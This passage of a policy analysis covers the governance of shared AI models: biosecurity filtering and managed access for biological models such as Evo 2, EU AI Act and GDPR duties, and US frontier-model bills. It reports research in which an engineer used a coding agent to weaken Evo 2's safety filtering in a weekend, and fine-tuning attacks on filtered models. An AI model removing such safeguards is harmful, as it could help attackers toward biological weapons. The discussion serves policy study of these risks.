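Restrictions imposed by the maker of a shared model also hinder research unrelated to the danger they target. The filter meant to keep Evo 2 from helping anyone design a human virus also removed viruses that infect crops and livestock, as well as those that researchers turn into carriers for gene therapy. A laboratory studying a tomato virus therefore gets a weaker model.

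The laboratory can retrain the model on the missing data, but so can an attacker. If a thousand laboratories and one attacker each spend a week doing this, the restriction delays the attacker by a week and takes the laboratories about 20 years of work in total. It might still be worthwhile if the attacker lacks the laboratories' skills and gives up. Much of its value therefore depends on attackers being less skilled than the laboratories.

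AI agents are narrowing that gap. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken Evo 2's safeguard in a weekend. The model's predictions improved on the viruses used for retraining, but the improvement on others wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think Evo 2 itself poses little risk, since other public models already do better at some tasks relevant to misuse, but they worry that developers of more dangerous models might rely on filtering alone.

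### Access for vetted users

Under managed access, the developer trains the full model, usually keeps the weights on its own servers, and checks who users are before giving them access. Righetti and colleagues recommend this for powerful biological models, with "know your customer" checks like those banks use. The table compares managed access with the two kinds of open release.

| Arrangement | Vaccine laboratory | Unaffiliated student | Attacker |
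|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, open weights | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| Filtered model, open weights | Has to restore the missing knowledge | Same, with fewer resources | Has to restore the missing knowledge |
| Full model, vetted users only | Full use, on the provider's terms | May fail the checks | Has to deceive the provider or steal access |

Managed access puts more of the burden on people who fail the checks, which is an improvement if most of them don't need the model. But some do, such as a student, a new company, or a laboratory in a country where the provider can't verify anyone. Approved users also have to send unpublished work to someone else's servers, and they may not be able to fine-tune the model or inspect its activations. The provider could let them download the weights, but a single leak would make the full model public permanently.

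Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment as a way for a developer to learn more before publishing a model's weights. The developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can then change its safeguards or release plans.

Vetting achieves little if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere or train one from public data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021. The database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Where data is this much harder to obtain than computing power, controlling access to new datasets may work better than controlling models. The researchers support a proposal to do this for data on dangerous viruses, and they also want governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen customers' orders.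 Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of defence because it works whichever model the customer used.

Makers of biological models have done little biosecurity testing voluntarily. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to such testing before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2.5% of model releases included any.

### How the EU divides the duty

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models and on the suppliers of systems built with them. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a company that supplies a triage tool must manage its risks and design it for human oversight, even if another company trained the underlying model.

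According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must document the model for regulators, publish a summary of the training data, adopt a copyright policy, and tell downstream developers what the model can and can't do and what data it was trained on. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them adversarially, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. None of these duties specifies whether a provider should change the backbone or filter the output.

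A shared representation can fall outside these duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The clinic's encoder generates none of these, however many products depend on it. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but it doesn't meet the definition either because it generates DNA sequences. The Commission allows exceptions for models that are general enough, so a maker of encoders can't be certain that the duties won't apply.

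According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this is the case when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

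The one-third threshold is very high. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so if a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, someone fine-tuning the whole model would need about 5 trillion to reach one third of the original computation. *Deep Ignorance* attacked its filtered models with about 300 million tokens, roughly 17,000 times fewer. The threshold is sensible for a clinic adapting a chatbot to its appointment notes, and even a modifier who crosses it only has to document the modification. But computation is a poor measure of danger, since a person can remove a model's safeguards without coming near the threshold.

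A draft statute by the American policy writer Dean Ball, which is not a bill before Congress, takes the opposite approach and would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights as the developer of the fine-tuned model. That would cover the person who removes the safeguards, but also the clinic.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, with enforcement through fines from August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like triage. The proposal would give downstream developers more time to comply, without a similar delay for the core duties of model providers.

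The Act doesn't settle who pays an injured patient. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. A revised product liability directive fills part of the gap for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets victims claim against the makers of both the defective component and the finished product.

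### When a model or a vector is personal data

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person, whatever its format. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models contain no personal data, because their weights record patterns among fragments of words rather than facts about individuals.

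The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract people's data directly from the model, and also very unlikely that the model would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators have to judge this case by case, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A developer who tested only a model's answers would have poor evidence on direct extraction, since hidden layers can retain information that the model no longer gives in its answers.

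The Opinion also gives downstream developers a duty to check the models they build on. If a model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should make an appropriate assessment of whether the original developer obtained the data lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't cover the model itself, though it still covers any patient data the clinic enters.

The Opinion concerns models, but the GDPR's test of identifiability also applies to databases of vectors. The clinic's vectors are personal data for the clinic, because it can link each one to a patient. It is less clear whether they are personal data for a storage company that holds only the vectors. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in 2025, an EU agency had passed comments to a consultancy under code numbers. The Court of Justice held that such data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no reasonable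 means of identifying anyone. A storage company could argue the same about vectors, but embedding inversion weakens that argument, at least for short texts, because it can recover a name from the vector itself.

Regulators have been clearer about learned representations of faces. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The company had collected billions of photographs from the internet and converted each face into a unique code for its search engine. The authority treated those codes as biometric data.

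### Frontier models in the United States

Congress had not passed a comparable law on AI models by early December 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, partly because the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models.

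The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three states that have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

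| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models have to meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

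All three place the main duty on the maker of the shared model. Outside testing also addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it can't prevent. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. Earlier in the year, by contrast, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it would have overridden state AI laws so broadly. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

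Two proposals would also shift the cost of harm towards developers. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits that third parties bring against AI companies (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The federal bills are unlikely to help with specialised shared models. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, covered only general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times as many as Evo 2 took. Its heavier duties applied only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. However, under that version, releasing a model's weights or enabling a new form of fine-tuning could count as a "substantial modification" that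 calls for a fresh risk assessment.

### Rules that reach the representation itself

Most of these rules apply to models, personal data or uses, and affect representations only indirectly. The July FRONTIER Act defined a model weight as a parameter that training adjusts, which excludes activations and stored embeddings. Stealing a frontier model's weights would have been a "critical safety incident", but stealing a vector database would have counted only if it led to one of the other listed events, such as a catastrophe.

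Privacy law comes closer to covering embeddings. Since 2025, California's consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. The law doesn't name embeddings, but a vector from which software can reconstruct a customer's message seems to fit the description.

The clearest example is a 2021 order from the US Federal Trade Commission against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The order defines a "face embedding" as data, such as a numeric vector, derived from an image of a person's face. Everalbum had to delete the embeddings of users who hadn't expressly consented, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. But the order bound only Everalbum, and its definition doesn't cover text.
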